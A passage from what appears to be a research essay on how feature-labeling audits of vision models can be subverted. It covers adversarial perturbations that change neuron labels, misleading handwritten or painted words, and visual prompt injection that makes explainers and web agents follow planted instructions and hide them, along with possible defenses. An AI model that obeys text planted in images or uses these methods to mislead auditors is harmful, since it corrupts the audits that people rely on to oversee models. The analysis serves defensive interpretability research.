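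An earlier attack suggests that this obstacle does not always prevent an attack from working. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge, 2021) targeted TCAV, a method that tests whether a concept matters to a classifier. The user supplies a few dozen pictures of the concept, such as stripes. TCAV finds the direction inside the model that separates them from random pictures, then measures how much a step in that direction raises the model's confidence in a class, such as zebras. The attack perturbed 40 pictures of stripes at ε = 8/255 to move the model's internal representation of each toward the average for a set of unrelated pictures. Across four layers of the InceptionV1 network, this lowered the importance of stripes for zebras from 0.66–0.90 to 0.17–0.44. Another version of the attack, which gives the paper its title, made pictures of corgis look important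 to the model's recognition of honeycombs.

The perturbations computed on InceptionV1 substantially lowered the score for stripes in two other networks, MobileNetV2 and a vision transformer, except in one of the transformer's layers.

It is less clear that perturbations aimed at a single neuron would transfer. Every network trained on ImageNet has to represent stripes somehow, and TCAV looks for the concept wherever it is. Unit 191 belongs to one network, and another network might spread its response to buses over several neurons. Pushing the whole representation of a photograph away from buses, as Brown and Kvinge did with stripes, might transfer better than lowering one neuron's activation.

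The choice of networks and labeling methods also limits the result. VGG16 and ResNet50 date from 2014 and 2015, and unlike MAIA, neither labeling method can check its answer on newly generated images.

### Defenses that assume honest images

Training a model on adversarial images makes it harder to fool, and Srivastava and colleagues tested whether it also protects the labels. They attacked a ResNet50 trained to withstand perturbations of ε = 2/255. In its second-to-last layer, this training reduced the share of Network Dissection labels that changed from 75% to 41% under attacks of the same size. Under attacks twice as large, it reduced the share from 99% to 76%, so most labels still changed.

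A model's predictions can also improve without its features becoming more stable. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained a vision transformer further on blurred photographs, and its accuracy on new blurred photographs rose from 65% to 75%. They also trained sparse autoencoders to compare the features active in a blurred photograph with those in the original, and the two sets were about as similar after the extra training as before. Blur is not an attack, so this only hints that a developer could truthfully report that a classifier had become more robust, while an auditor would find its features no more stable.

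Statistical guarantees are another possible defense. Srivastava's co-authors later worked on these in Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*. They ask how far a label's score on the probing set can be from its true score on all the images the set represents. If the score is accuracy (how often the neuron is active exactly when the concept is present), then with probability at least 1 − p, no concept's measured score is off by more than

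√( ln(2C / p) / 2n ),

where C is the number of candidate concepts and n the number of images. With 1,000 concepts, 63,296 images and p = 0.05, the bound is about 0.009, or less than one percentage point.

The theorem applies only when the probing images are independent random samples from the distribution of interest. An attacker who alters 2,532 chosen photographs violates this condition, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything about ordinary photographs, even with a probing set as large as the one in the unit 191 experiment.

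Yan and colleagues also propose a check on whether a label is stable. It draws 100 new probing sets at random from the original, allowing repeated images, labels the neuron on each set, and reports the labels that together account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. This should help against an unlucky sample. It would probably fail against the attack on unit 191, because every new set would include altered photographs. The sets would contain about 2,532 of them on average, and about 95% of the sets would have between 2,430 and 2,630. The neuron could be labeled "bed" in nearly every run, and the auditor would then conclude that the label was reliable.

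### Sparse autoencoders under attack

Newer pipelines usually label the features of sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons. The clearest evidence on how these features behave under attack comes from experiments on text. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) changed a single token (a word or part of a word) in prompts to open language models, then compared the most active features before and after.

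One well-chosen token was usually enough for an attack to succeed. In the main experiment, on the model Gemma2-9B, only 20–30% of the original top features remained after an attack meant to cause as much change as possible. An attack meant to imitate an unrelated prompt nearly doubled the overlap with that prompt's features. Attacks could also switch individual features on or off. These succeeded for more than 60% of the selected features, and for about 90% when the goal was to switch a feature off. They consistently failed to switch on the features with the lowest activations, probably because many of those never respond to anything.

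The language model's activations still seemed to encode what the prompt was about. The team trained simple classifiers on them to detect one broad property of each prompt, such as whether it was harmful or whether a headline was about business. After the attack, these classifiers missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often. Li, Srinivas and colleagues conclude that the weakness is mainly in the sparse autoencoder. The test only partly supports this, because finer details can change while the broad topic remains detectable. The autoencoder's only input is the model's activations, so those must have changed at least a little.

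Replacing a word with a synonym reduced the overlap by about 30% but never switched any of the selected features on or off, so manipulating a particular feature took a deliberate search.

Most of these experiments changed which features a prompt activates, not the description of any feature. In the one closest to an attack on labeling, the team chose features with clear published labels, took the passages that activated them most (the text equivalent of exemplars), and found single-token changes that switched the features off. If someone changed all of a feature's top passages this way before the pipeline ran, which the paper does not do, other passages would take their place, and the explainer would describe those.

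For images, the closest equivalent is an exploratory appendix to Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They generated 10,000 pairs of original and attacked images for a CLIP model at ε = 0.02, or about 5/255, keeping only pairs in which the attack succeeded. They then replaced one layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. CLIP would have recovered if the autoencoder had filtered out the perturbation, but it mostly did not recover. Its accuracy on the attacked images rose from 0% to only 1% or 2% in three of the four layers reported, and to 11% in the last, where the reconstruction also cut accuracy on clean images from 100% to 86%. With random noise of a similar kind, accuracy stayed at 98% without the autoencoder.

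The perturbation therefore passes through the autoencoder's features and must change some of them enough to alter the prediction. The appendix plots how many features the two versions of an image share, but it doesn't label any, so it can't show whether a label would change.

The main part of the paper offers a reason why tiny changes can have such effects. A network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap, and a reading of one feature picks up a little of the others:

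reading of feature j = its own activation + the sum, over other features, of (their activation × their overlap with j).

In an ordinary image few features are active, so their overlaps with feature j add little to its reading. An attacker can produce combinations of features that ordinary images don't. If a perturbation raises 200 features by only 0.1 each, and each overlaps with feature j by 0.05, the reading of j rises by 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1, although nothing in the picture is related to j. In small artificial networks where the researchers could calculate the best attack in advance, the attacks they found by search matched it closely. They present this effect as one sufficient cause of adversarial vulnerability, but not the only one.

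The same sensitivity could help an auditor. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the pattern of active autoencoder features in a vision-language model differs between collections of standard and naturally misleading photographs. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses this kind of signal in a detector called SAEgis, which finds features that respond to attacks and flags images that activate them. It performed well even on types of images and attacks it hadn't been fitted to.

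An auditor could run a supplied probing set through such a detector before labeling anything. But the detector was designed for attacks that change a vision-language model's answers. The perturbations used on unit 191 have a narrower goal and target a different model, so they may be harder to detect. An attacker who knew about the detector could also add another term to the objective that penalizes any perturbation the detector would flag.

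## Misleading words in the picture

The attack on unit 191 required the subject model's parameters and computed changes to hundreds or thousands of photographs, depending on the labeling method. Handwritten words can mislead a vision model without either. In 2021, OpenAI described a neuron in CLIP that responds to both pictures of piggy banks and the string "$$$". By making this neuron fire, the researchers could get CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank. Photographs of handwritten words often fooled CLIP too. OpenAI called these typographic attacks.

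Other CLIP neurons behave similarly. One responds to pictures of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. CLIP's training probably encourages this, because CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and a caption containing "spider" fits both a photograph of the animal and a photograph of a book with that word on its cover.

The explainer in a labeling pipeline could therefore report a word that the feature ignores, or leave out a word that the feature detects.

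### How a written word reaches CLIP's output

*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) traces how written words in a picture affect CLIP models. The models it studies cut a picture into square patches and keep a list of numbers for each patch. They also keep one extra list, the class token, which becomes the model's summary of the whole picture. Components called attention heads copy information between these lists, and each head computes weights that determine how much it copies from each list. A written word affects the summary when heads copy information about it from the patches into the class token.

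The team wrote a wrong class name on each photograph in a 100-class subset of ImageNet. At every layer, they trained one simple classifier to recover the object from the class token and another to recover the written word. Accuracy for the object rose gradually through the layers. Accuracy for the word stayed low at first, then climbed steeply in the second half of the network and passed 99% by the last layer.

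To find the heads responsible, the team added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and scored each head by how much of the class token's attention it directed there:

score = the sum, over all images, of (attention to patches with text ÷ attention to all patches)

Most heads showed no preference for the text. A few, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the average. The written word became easy to recover only after the layers containing these heads.

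A head's attention to text doesn't prove that it transmits the text, so the team also intervened on the heads. When the class token attends to itself, the head copies nothing from the picture. Increasing this self-attention in the suspect heads weakened the attacks, and reducing it strengthened them. In one example, the probability of the true object, a firearm, rose from 3% to 75%, while that of the written word, "banana", fell from 97% to 25%.

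The most text-focused head in the smallest model also reacted to some unaltered ImageNet photographs, many of which contained watermarks or copyright notices. A pipeline that takes its exemplars from ImageNet may therefore show the explainer images that contain text even if nobody has tampered with them.

### A sticky note beside the object

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) is the largest set of real photographs for testing this. Nine people took 1,162 photographs of 660 kinds of object, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock next to the word "taxi". The team then made two copies of each photograph, one with the writing covered in the note's color and one with the word added back digitally.

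They tested 99 CLIP-style models by checking whether each picture was closer to the object's name or to the written word. Accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points on average when the writing was visible, and by 36 points with the digital version. They also asked vision-language models "What entity is depicted in the image?" and had them choose between the same two answers.

| Model | Accuracy, writing covered | Accuracy, writing visible |
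|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L-14 | 99.1% | 40.1% |
| SigLIP, average of 11 models | 99.6% | 85.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Guessing would score 50%, so OpenAI's CLIP did worse than chance: it usually picked the written word.

SigLIP is a later relative of CLIP with a different training objective, but the objective probably explains only a small part of the gap. When Westerhoff and colleagues compared models trained on the same data, SigLIP models averaged 76% and CLIP models averaged 69%. Training data made a bigger difference. One CLIP architecture scored from 68% to 92%, depending on which of ten datasets it was trained on.

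The average drop also includes 13 models, trained on small datasets, that scored about the same with and without visible writing. These models were less accurate to begin with (73–91%) and had probably never learned to read text in images. The other 86 models must have lost about 30 points on average.

Newer vision-language models handle sticky notes better, but a more careful attacker can still mislead them. In *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026), GPT-4.1-mini answered 99% of questions about the SCAM photographs correctly, and InternVL3.5-8B, an open model, answered 79%. On another benchmark, where a vision-language model wrote misleading text to suit each picture, the two models scored 55% and 4.5%. Replacing that text with irrelevant words raised the scores to 77% and 39%, so the misleading text clearly caused many of the errors, though some of the questions may be hard even without added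 text.

### Is it a mistake to report the word?

CLIP's choice of "taxi" is arguably not a mistake. The picture of the clock does contain that word, and CLIP's training rewards detecting it. The test offers only two labels, "a photo of a clock" and "a photo of a taxi", and neither fully describes the scene. Given a label such as "a clock beside a note that says taxi", CLIP might well have chosen it. Hufe and colleagues' classifiers lend this view some support, since they could recover information about both the object and the word from the same class token.

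The phrasing of the labels probably explains part of the effect. Westerhoff and colleagues averaged over 32 phrasings, so no single phrasing is responsible, but each names only one thing and so can't describe both the object and the note. The objection is weaker for the vision-language models. They had to say what the image depicted, which makes "taxi" plainly wrong, and Gemma 3 12B still got only 52% right. Adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the question made little difference. GPT-4o got 97% right, which suggests that a model can read the note and still name the object.

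For feature labeling, it hardly matters whether CLIP's behavior is reasonable. A tool like CLIP-Dissect chooses labels from a fixed list of words, which is unlikely to include "clock beside a note that says taxi". If CLIP places the exemplars close to "taxi", the tool may give a clock neuron that label, and an auditor will assume it describes the neuron.

### A word that the feature ignores

Suppose a developer paints "AMBULANCE", as in the earlier example, on the buses in all 15 of the bus neuron's exemplars. The neuron doesn't respond to lettering, so its activations barely change and the 15 photographs stay at the top of the ranking. The developer keeps the same exemplars and changes only the lettering the explainer reads, whereas the attack that disguised unit 191 from MILAN had to replace the exemplars, which meant changing 800 photographs.

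No one appears to have published this experiment, so the step from misclassified pictures to false feature labels is an inference, and it may not hold. An explainer that can write any description could answer "buses with AMBULANCE painted on the side", which would be accurate and would alert the auditor. A model that resists misleading text as well as GPT-4o does might just write "buses".

The explainer's task makes the attack more plausible. Pipelines prompt the explainer to identify what the exemplars have in common, and a word painted on all 15 is a correct answer.

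Averaging over exemplars, which can dilute a single odd picture, gives little protection against a repeated word. Bouanani and colleagues describe a labeling method that averages the CLIP representations of a feature's exemplars, then picks the closest text. In simplified form:

average = a × (what the feature detects) + b × (what else the exemplars share)

If the 15 buses are in 15 different streets, the streets largely cancel out, but the word remains because it is the same in every exemplar. If only three of the exemplars contained the word, b would be a fifth as large.

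Bouanani and colleagues' method uses contrasting pictures that barely activate the feature. If some of these pictures contained the word "ambulance", the method could subtract it. A developer could prevent this by painting the word only on buses, so that none of the contrasting pictures contained it. The auditor could respond by printing "AMBULANCE" on a picture of a fruit bowl, which doesn't activate the neuron, and adding that picture to the comparison.

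### A word that the feature detects

The opposite error is to label the piggy bank neuron "piggy banks". That label fits many of the neuron's exemplars, but it omits that someone could also activate the neuron by writing "$$$" on a picture of a dog.

Such features are still common in recent models. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) trains a version of CLIP whose features are meant to be easy to name, and names each one after the words that activate it most. The pictures that most activate its "dog" and "cat" features include realistic photographs, abstract logos and written text. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and Berend, 2025) automatically searched several CLIP models for components that respond to unexpected things and found hundreds, some linked to lettering.

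*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, the paper that introduced MILAN, comes closest to testing a labeling pipeline directly. It trained a classifier on ten ImageNet classes, with the correct class name printed in the corner of half the training pictures. The classifier's accuracy was 58.8% on test pictures with random class names in the corner, compared with 69.9% on pictures without misleading text.

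MILAN's descriptions of 300 of the 1,024 units examined included "text", "word" or "letter". Deleting 13 of these units raised accuracy on the misleading pictures by 4.9 points. Deleting units without regard to their descriptions raised it by less than one point, so at least some of the descriptions were accurate.

In this experiment the labeler recognized the writing and wasn't misled by it, but its descriptions could be vague. A unit that responded to the words "airline" and "truck" was labeled "words and letters", so an auditor wouldn't know which words mattered. The count of 300 is also based on these descriptions, and it may include some units that didn't respond to text, because the training pictures contained so much lettering.

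### Removing the text

An auditor can distinguish the two errors by removing the text from the exemplars, measuring the activations again and asking the explainer for a new description. On the painted buses, the bus neuron's activation might go from 8.9 to 8.8 while the description changes from "ambulances" to "buses". Now take a neuron whose exemplars are piggy banks with "$$$" printed on them. Its activation might fall from 9.0 to 5.5 while the description remains "piggy banks". The possible results are:

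| | Description stays the same | Description changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Activation stays the same** | No sign that the text mattered | The explainer reported a word that the feature ignores |
| **Activation falls** | The description omits a word that the feature detects | Feature and explainer both used the text, so the label should mention writing |

The top-left result can be misleading because some features respond to either of two things but no more strongly to both together. If a piggy bank produces an activation of 8, "$$$" produces 8 and the combination also produces 8, removing the dollar signs changes nothing. The auditor therefore also needs to add the text to unrelated pictures. If adding "$$$" to a picture of a dog raises the activation from 0 to 8, the feature responds to the text. Digital text should be enough for this test, since it fooled the models in SCAM at least as well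 as handwriting did.

Covering the text also removes part of the picture, which could lower the activation even if the feature ignores words. Covering an area of the same size elsewhere would show how much of the drop this explains. Another check is to replace the word with meaningless letters. The feature probably detects lettering in general if the activation stays high, and that particular word or its meaning if the activation drops.

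Misleading text still lowers accuracy if it stays legible after editing. Lu and colleagues edited the misleading text in 600 pictures and tested two vision-language models on them. Edits that left the words legible, such as a slight blur, lower contrast or a different font, raised average accuracy from 57% to only 65%. Deleting the words or changing their meaning raised it to 87%, close to the 89% on the original pictures.

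It also has to find all the text. For *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) made 300 images in which one phrase in sharp outlines lies on top of another in soft shading. People read both phrases in 96% of the images. Six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, read the outlined phrase well but the shaded one at most 1% of the time, even when told it was there. When the researchers shrank the images from 512 to 64 pixels across, the outlines disappeared and the models read the shaded phrase almost perfectly.

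The study tested transcription, but it suggests a way to evade the removal test. Many vision models shrink pictures before processing them. A subject model that works at low resolution could respond to the shaded word while an explainer that works at high resolution reads only the outlined one. An auditor who relied on the explainer to find the text would then remove the wrong word. Nobody seems to have tried this, and the study tested only two sizes, so we don't know how small the subject model's pictures would have to be.

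### Defenses and their price

Hufe and colleagues used their analysis to build a defense. They rank the heads by how much they attend to text, then block them one at a time from writing to the class token. They keep each change that improves accuracy on pictures with misleading text, and stop before accuracy on ordinary pictures falls by a full percentage point. In the smallest model, they blocked 8 of the 144 heads. In a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions, misleading text in the pictures had lowered accuracy on one dataset from 84% to 62%, and the defense raised it to 81%.

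Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, find the heads by taking random directions inside each one and measuring how strongly the information along them comes from patches with text. With the same small sample of images, their method was about six points more accurate on average than that of Hufe and colleagues. The advantage was smaller against the results Hufe and colleagues had obtained with much more data. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses sparse-autoencoder features for the same purpose.

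The benchmarks in this table differ, so only the change within each row is meaningful, except that the first two rows use the same model and pictures:

| Defense | Model | Accuracy under attack | With defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling heads (Hufe and colleagues) | CLIP ViT-G | 46.7% | 68.8% |
| Detecting and blurring text (Hufe and colleagues) | CLIP ViT-G | 46.7% | 79.6% |
| Disabling heads (Liu and colleagues) | CLIP ViT-H | 53.4% | 76.2% |
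| Disabling heads (Liu and colleagues) | Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.1% | 71.7% |
| Replacing text (Lu and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.8% | 78.0% |
| Replacing text (Lu and colleagues) | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 85.8% |

Hufe and colleagues included the heavy blur as a simple baseline, and it beat their own method on misleading text in all five CLIP models they tested. The blur needs no access to the model's internals, but it has to run on every picture.

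Disabling heads might help labeling tools that use CLIP's summary directly, but it seems to do little for explainers that answer in text. These usually use the individual patches, where the word remains, and Liu and colleagues gained less than two points on each of the seven recent vision-language models they tested. Starting with a more robust image encoder may not be enough either. Westerhoff and colleagues rebuilt a small LLaVA model around an encoder that resisted sticky notes much better than the original, but the new model scored 45% on the attacked photographs, compared with 55% for the old model. They made only one such model and didn't tune it, so this is weak evidence.

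All these defenses treat text as a distraction, even though an explainer needs it to identify a feature that detects writing. An explainer that can't read will describe whatever else is in the exemplars. Hufe and colleagues found that their method lowered models' scores on a test of recognizing printed words by between 8 and 30 points, with the smallest model falling from 56% to 25%. They recommend the altered models only where reading isn't needed. A labeler that couldn't read at all would have missed the text units found with MILAN, so researchers wouldn't have known which 13 to delete.

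A text-blind explainer could help a dishonest developer. Suppose a security-camera classifier ignores anyone holding a card with a certain word on it. The exemplars for the responsible feature would show people holding cards, and the explainer might label it "people holding paper", leaving out the word.

Lu and colleagues' method tries to avoid this loss. It makes two copies of the picture, replaces the suspicious text with a different irrelevant word in each, and accepts the model's new answer only if it is the same for both. If the answers differ, the text was probably needed, so the method keeps the original answer. With this rule, Qwen2.5-VL kept 80% of its score on questions that require reading, compared with 40% when a single edit decided the answer. But the rule would fail in the example of people holding cards. The model would answer "people holding paper" for both copies, so the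 method would accept that answer. Detecting that the word mattered would require measuring the feature's activation, which the method doesn't do.

An explainer could instead describe the exemplars twice, once with the text and once without. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) presents an image encoder that takes written instructions. Telling it to ignore text made it more resistant to misleading words printed on ImageNet pictures, and it could identify those words when told to attend to them. The paper doesn't try the encoder in a labeling pipeline, but such an encoder could provide both descriptions there without anyone editing the pictures. The auditor would still have to measure the feature's activation with and without the text to know which description to believe.

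## Instructions placed in images

In visual prompt injection, an attacker writes instructions in an image to try to change the task of the model that reads it. The attacker might tell the explainer to disregard the other exemplars or to give the feature a harmless label. The word "AMBULANCE" on a bus, by contrast, gives the explainer false evidence but leaves its task the same.

A model can resist misleading words in an image and still be vulnerable to prompt injection. An explainer that never confused lettering with objects would correctly report a bus with an instruction painted on it, but might then follow the instruction.

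### Why a model might obey a picture

Vision-language models turn the user's words and patches of the picture into the same kind of lists of numbers, then process everything as one sequence. They have no strict separation between commands and data, unlike a database, where a programmer can mark a customer's name as data so that the database won't execute it. Developers train models to give some sources of instructions priority over others, but this behavior is learned, and unusual input can make it fail.

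Some attacks target this habit directly by imitating the formatting that separates one speaker's text from another's. The model processes a convincing imitation as part of the same sequence as the real formatting. In a large competition described below, this was one of the more effective strategies against both GPT and Claude models.

### Agents that obeyed a web page

Most tests of visual prompt injection involve agents that operate websites for a user. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim et al., 2025) contains 306 pages that imitate Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email client. The user gives the agent a harmless task, such as finding the cheapest glasses. A pop-up, chat message or email on the page contains a different task, such as finding a file of bank details and copying them into a form. Three language models read a log of the agent's actions and decide by majority vote whether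 it attempted the planted task and whether it completed it.

The benchmark covers two kinds of agent. Computer-use agents see screenshots and control a whole machine, including its files. Browser agents work only on web pages. These are the percentages of cases in which the agent completed the planted task:

| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 51.3 | 44.9 |
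| Computer use, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 31.7 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 46.2 | 37.2 |
| Browser, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 96.5 | 16.7 | 36.7 |
| Browser, GPT-5 | 96.5 | 84.2 | 96.5 | 76.7 | 50.0 |

The paper's headline figures are 51% for computer-use agents and 100% for browser agents. The reported rates imply that the 51% comes from only 13 Messenger cases, each run three times. Browser agents could also read the planted text in the page's code, so the 100% doesn't measure the effect of images alone. DeepSeek-V3, which can't process images, attempted the planted task every time on Amazon, Booking and BBC. The computer-use results are therefore better evidence about images.

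On the email pages, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the planted task 96.67% of the time when the user asked it to reply to emails, but only 16.67% of the time when the user asked for a summary. The lower rate for summaries seems reassuring for explainers, whose work is closer to summarizing than to shopping. Cao and colleagues conclude that agents are more likely to adopt an instruction that resembles the task they already have.

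There are two reasons not to rely on this. First, the BBC task was also to summarize, and the same model attempted the planted task 94.7% of the time. Second, the planted tasks, such as sending messages or moving files, had little to do with summarizing. An attacker targeting an explainer would ask for a particular description, and writing descriptions is the explainer's job. If compliance depends on resemblance to the task, such an attack is close to the worst case.

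### Size, blur and resemblance to text

An instruction can't work if the model can't read it. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, measured how legibility affects success. They took 1,000 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, drew each in black on a white square 1,024 pixels across, and asked four models to follow the instructions in the image. The user's request and the picture therefore agreed, so the test measures whether a model reads a harmful request and complies with it, not whether a picture can override a user's task. The percentages of prompts that succeeded were:

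| How the model received the prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As ordinary text | 35.6 | 46.6 | 85.0 | 48.9 |
| Image, 6-pixel font | 0.3 | 1.2 | 15.0 | 23.9 |
| Image, 10-pixel font | 6.4 | 21.6 | 73.5 | 43.1 |
| Image, 20-pixel font | 6.0 | 18.0 | 74.5 | 43.4 |
| The same, rotated 30° | 6.1 | 8.3 | 37.7 | 24.9 |
| The same, heavily blurred | 2.7 | 0.7 | 26.7 | 25.2 |

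Success rises steeply up to about 10 pixels and then levels off. GPT-4o and Claude were also much more likely to comply with a prompt given as text than with an image of the same prompt.

The team suspected that a picture of a sentence works when the model represents it much as it would represent the sentence itself. To test this, they used two separate models that compare images with text, as CLIP does. They scaled the vector for the image and the vector for the text to length 1, and measured the distance d between them. For vectors of that length,

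d² = 2 − 2 cos θ,

where θ is the angle between them. With one of the models, the average distance fell from 1.265 at 6 pixels to 1.090 at 28 pixels, so cos θ rose from 0.20 to 0.41. Across the twelve font sizes, the correlation between distance and success was between −0.71 and −0.93, depending on which models they compared.

This fits the hypothesis but supports it only weakly. As the font size grows beyond 10 or 12 pixels, the distance keeps shrinking but success hardly changes, so much of the correlation must come from the smallest fonts, which the models can barely read. The distance may measure little more than legibility.

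In a labeling pipeline, text placed in an image must be large enough for the explainer to read. Many image classifiers work on pictures 224 pixels across. If the explainer received exemplars at that size and needed the same 10-pixel text, each line would take up about 4.5% of the picture's height, compared with 1% in these experiments, and a full sentence could cover a noticeable part of a bus.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

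*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people tried to plant instructions in material that an agent would read. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. To count as a success, an attack usually had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer.

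Only 8 of the 41 scenarios used screenshots, and three of the models skipped those because they couldn't take images. Attacks succeeded 3.13% of the time with screenshots, 4.82% against agents using text-based tools and 2.51% against coding agents. Some models were more vulnerable to screenshots than to text-based tools, though. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model overall, succeeded in 16.2% of screenshot attempts and 8.9% of tool attempts. For Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant, the figures were 1.1% and 0.6%.

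These percentages could be too high or too low as estimates of how often real attacks succeed. Contestants saw the agent's conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for, which real attackers rarely do. But the rates also include every failed experiment by beginners. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5.

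The reruns also show how well attacks transfer between models. The 44 selected attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the selected attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus 4.5. An auditor therefore gains little by keeping the choice of explainer secret, unless that explainer is among the most resistant available.

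### How current models compare

The models in these studies are no longer the newest, and resistance has improved quickly. But in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was still vulnerable when it operated a graphical interface. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. None of the attacks worked in a restricted coding environment.

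The Decoder reported that by July, browser agents using Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software had resisted every attack in 129 test scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%. On a more general benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, calls the model the company's most robust yet on an external injection benchmark.

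OpenAI and Google are harder to compare. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model scored 97.13% against instructions hidden in outside content and 99.99% against direct attempts to override its instructions. The first score means a failure rate of 2.87%, but it isn't specific to images. For the previous generation, VentureBeat's comparison found that OpenAI had tested GPT-5.5 only on connectors, which link the model to outside services, and that Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3.x. Dziemian and colleagues did rerun selected attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, and 16% of them worked.

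A success rate of 2% or 3% would be low if attacks on the explainer were random, but an audited developer can prepare. If the explainer is public, the developer can privately test hundreds of versions of an image and submit only one that works, so the relevant figure is the success rate after many attempts. Repetition has limits, however. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 79%. It took 200, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others.

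### The feature chooses the pictures

An attacker targeting a web agent can put an instruction where the agent is bound to look, but in a labeling pipeline, an image carrying an instruction has to rank among the exemplars before the labeling model sees it.

Text in an image can make that harder by lowering the image's activation. If a few lines of text across the school bus in the earlier example lowered its activation from 8.7 to 7.0, it would still rank third in a set of eight photographs, because the next candidate is a tram at 4.0. In a set of 50,000 with hundreds of buses, many buses without text would outrank it, and the text would never reach the explainer. The larger the probing set, the less the text can lower the activation before the image is excluded.

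Masking is a second obstacle in pipelines that use it, because it would hide an instruction written in the sky above the bus. The attacker would have to write on the bus itself, where the text is most likely to interfere with the activation.

Neither obstacle is very effective when the feature responds to writing, because such a feature would activate more strongly on images with text, and the mask would leave the text visible. A developer can also get around the ranking by testing marked photographs in advance, or by adding an invisible perturbation that raises the feature's activation. With the perturbation, the picture would have two alterations, one to get it selected and one to influence the explainer.

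### What an explainer could do if it obeyed

If the explainer only captions exemplars, the worst it can do is write a bad description. Scoring on clean images would probably expose a specific false description such as "ambulances", so a vague one might serve the attacker better. If the instruction led the explainer to write "assorted outdoor scenes", the description would score badly, but so do many descriptions written without an attack, as with GPT-2's neurons. An auditor with thousands of features to review would probably skip one that seemed to have no particular meaning.

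If an explainer also runs code, as MAIA does, an instruction could also influence which experiments it runs and what it records in its log. If its programs can reach other files or the internet, the harm could extend beyond the audit, as it did for the computer-use agents in VPI-Bench. The auditor might not notice any of this from the final report. In the competition, when Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the planted action, its final answer also met the contest's requirements, such as hiding what had happened, about 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Claude Opus 4.5.

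In a third design, a separate instance of the model describes each image, and another instance then compares the descriptions. An instruction in one photograph can't directly affect how the model reads the other 14, and a single odd description would stand out. But an instance that transcribed the writing would pass the instruction on as ordinary text. GPT-4o and Claude complied with harmful prompts far more often when they were given as text than as pictures, so transcription could make the instruction more effective. Limiting each description to a few words about visible objects would reduce the risk, but it would also omit lettering that the feature might respond to.

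### One picture or all fifteen

A misleading word works best when it appears in every exemplar, but an instruction might need to appear in only one, because the other 14 photographs won't affect the explanation if the explainer follows the instruction.

Repeating the instruction would give the explainer more chances to follow it, but also more chances to report it. "AMBULANCE" could plausibly appear on a vehicle, but there is no ordinary reason for 15 buses to carry a sentence addressed to an AI system. An explainer that described the exemplars as "buses with instructions written on them" would have exposed the attack.

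How often a model would notice an injected instruction seems to depend on the setting. In VPI-Bench, Claude Sonnet 3.5 explicitly recognized the attack in about two-thirds of the Booking and BBC cases, where the instruction arrived in a pop-up. In email, where people do write requests, neither Claude model recognized more than 16% of attacks. A photograph is an unusual place for a request to an AI, so an explainer might be more suspicious than an email assistant. But auditors would benefit only if the explainer could report what it had noticed, and a pipeline that accepts only a short label would leave no room for that.

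### Defenses

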